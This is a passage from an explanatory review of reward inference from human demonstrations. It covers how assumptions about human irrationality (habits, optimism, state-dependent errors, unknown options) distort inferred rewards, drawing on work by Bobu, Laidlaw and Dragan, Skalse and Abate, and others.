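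If we treat the three paths as roads leaving one junction, we can also estimate the weight w on log k(x) from the discussion of MaxEnt IRL. The estimate is 0.74, which is closer to the LMDP with uniform passive dynamics (w = 1) than to MaxEnt IRL (w = 0), but the interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. The taxi data, by contrast, seemed to favour counting routes. One possible reason for the difference is that a taxi driver may find a road blocked and benefit from having alternatives, while the participants saw complete paths on a screen and faced no such uncertainty.

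Bobu and colleagues then simulated the inverse problem, using eight true rewards and 150 random sets of demonstrations for each. Inferences were better with whichever model, LESS or the standard one, had generated the demonstrations. They attribute the difference to how many similar trajectories surround a demonstration. The standard model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because these reduce the demonstration's probability even under the correct reward, and too much from a demonstration with few.

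In their last experiment, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the researchers measured how consistent the inferred rewards were. A program cannot list all possible arm movements, so it has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of them, and ideally the inferred reward should not depend on the sample. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the other model with samples of up to 100 movements, and the two models did equally well with 300 or more.

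When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, the standard model was the more consistent one. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparsely populated regions dominate its inference, so it gives much the same answer every time. They do not know whether that answer is more accurate.

### Errors that repeat

The standard model also assumes that repeated choices are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but she has taken route A on each of the last four days. An observer who knows her reward and uses the standard model would still predict route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because the model treats the earlier choices as unrelated errors.

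When the reward is unknown, the same assumption leads the observer to overstate the evidence. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 2 or that B is better by 2. One choice of A favours the first by exp(2), or about 7.4 to one. Four independent choices of A favour it by exp(8), or about 3,000 to one. But if she chose a route once and then repeated it out of habit, the four days contain only one decision, and the odds should still be 7.4 to one.

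Laidlaw and Dragan replace the distribution over trajectories with a distribution over policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π. A person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps it. The observer starts with the whole distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it after every action, so after four days on route A he expects a fifth.

A policy assigns probabilities to every action in every state, so there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a few random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each setting of the random numbers stands for one policy, so the observer only has to infer which settings fit the person's actions. In a grid world where an agent repeatedly fetches apples, one of these numbers came to control the agent's route around an obstacle on the way to the tree,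 and another controlled its route back.

They tested the model on human play in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted people's actions far more accurately than the standard model, which in some kitchens did no better than a random baseline. It did about as well as a network trained to imitate a much larger set of human games, and it adapted to a player within a single game of less than three minutes.

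This is strong evidence that human errors persist, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence about inferring rewards, because the goal of the game was known in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a more accurate model of behaviour will also make the inferred rewards more accurate, but they do not test this. Their model still assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time.

Errors may also cluster in certain places, for instance at a confusing junction. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) allows for this by letting the coefficient β vary from state to state. This makes the model more flexible but the reward harder to identify. If the driver takes each of two turns equally often at one junction, she may be indifferent between them, or β may be close to zero there.

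### Irrationality that helps

An observer who knows a demonstrator's bias can sometimes learn more from that demonstrator than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with an agent near a hole and two rewards whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one is larger.

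For example, suppose staying away has a reward of 0. Two risky paths lead to prizes worth 1 and 4, but on each path the demonstrator has a probability of 1/2 of falling into the hole instead, with a reward of −10. A demonstrator who follows the exponential rule with correct averages values the paths at −4.5 and −3. She stays away 94 per cent of the time, so the observer seldom sees her choose between the prizes. A complete optimist ignores the hole and values the paths at 1 and 4. She goes for the larger prize 94 per cent of the time, and an observer who knows she is an optimist soon learns which prize she prefers and by how much.

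If the observer assumes that the demonstrator is a realist, however, he has to explain why she risks the fall. He knows that the hole is worth −10, so he infers prizes of 12 and 18, which make the averages 1 and 4. He has ranked the prizes correctly but overestimated the value of both. A robot that maximised the inferred reward would also take the risk, though staying away is better for the demonstrator.

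Skalse and Abate report that in this study's experiments, wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Other researchers have built models of demonstrators who are sensitive to risk, or who discount the near future steeply and the distant future only slightly, as many people appear to do.

The observer must also know which options the demonstrator had. If the driver sits through twenty jams because she does not know about the exit, an observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers waiting. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference.

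### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this with a differentiable planner, a program that works out what to do and whose parameters can be adjusted gradually until it plans as the demonstrator does. Learning the planner sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates an exact one, and the accuracy lost through this approximation far outweighed the gain. Better planners than those available in 2019 might change this result. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

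A deeper problem would remain even with a perfect planner. In the exponential rule, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged. A driver who seeks short journeys therefore behaves exactly like one who seeks long journeys and reliably chooses what she likes least. The data can't exclude the second description, which is hardly more complicated than the first. More generally, as Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an algorithm cannot be relied on to find the right reward and behavioural model if it learns both from one data set and selects the simplest pair. The observer has to assume something about how people behave, for example that they usually do better than chance by their own standards.

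### A right prediction from a wrong reward

The exponential model is still useful despite these failures. It leads to convex problems in the cases described earlier, and it predicted the taxi drivers' routes better than the alternatives that Ziebart and colleagues tried. It also needs little data. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that models based on rewards tend to carry over to new environments more easily than imitation does, and that the exponential rule has helped robots assist people whose goals they had to infer during the task. Competing models require more from the observer, such as a measure of similarity for LESS or a trained network for the distribution over policies.

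Garrabe and colleagues showed with a pendulum that an inferred cost can be useful even if it is not the true one. In a pendulum simulation by Wang and colleagues, controllers based on an inferred cost handled unfamiliar conditions and errors in the pendulum model better than controllers trained to copy the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate's criticism applies when the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants. They accept that the inferred reward need not match her intentions if the aim is only to imitate her.

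The walk to work shows how these aims differ. The standard model failed to predict route A because the observer held the reward fixed. If he instead infers the reward from the first four days, the model assigns a higher reward to A and correctly predicts A on the fifth. The prediction will probably stay correct for as long as the habit lasts. But the inferred reward is wrong, since B suits her better, and a navigation service that used it would keep recommending the worse route. More mornings of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. He would learn more if roadworks closed route A for a week. If she tried B and kept using it after A reopened, that would suggest she had taken A out of habit.
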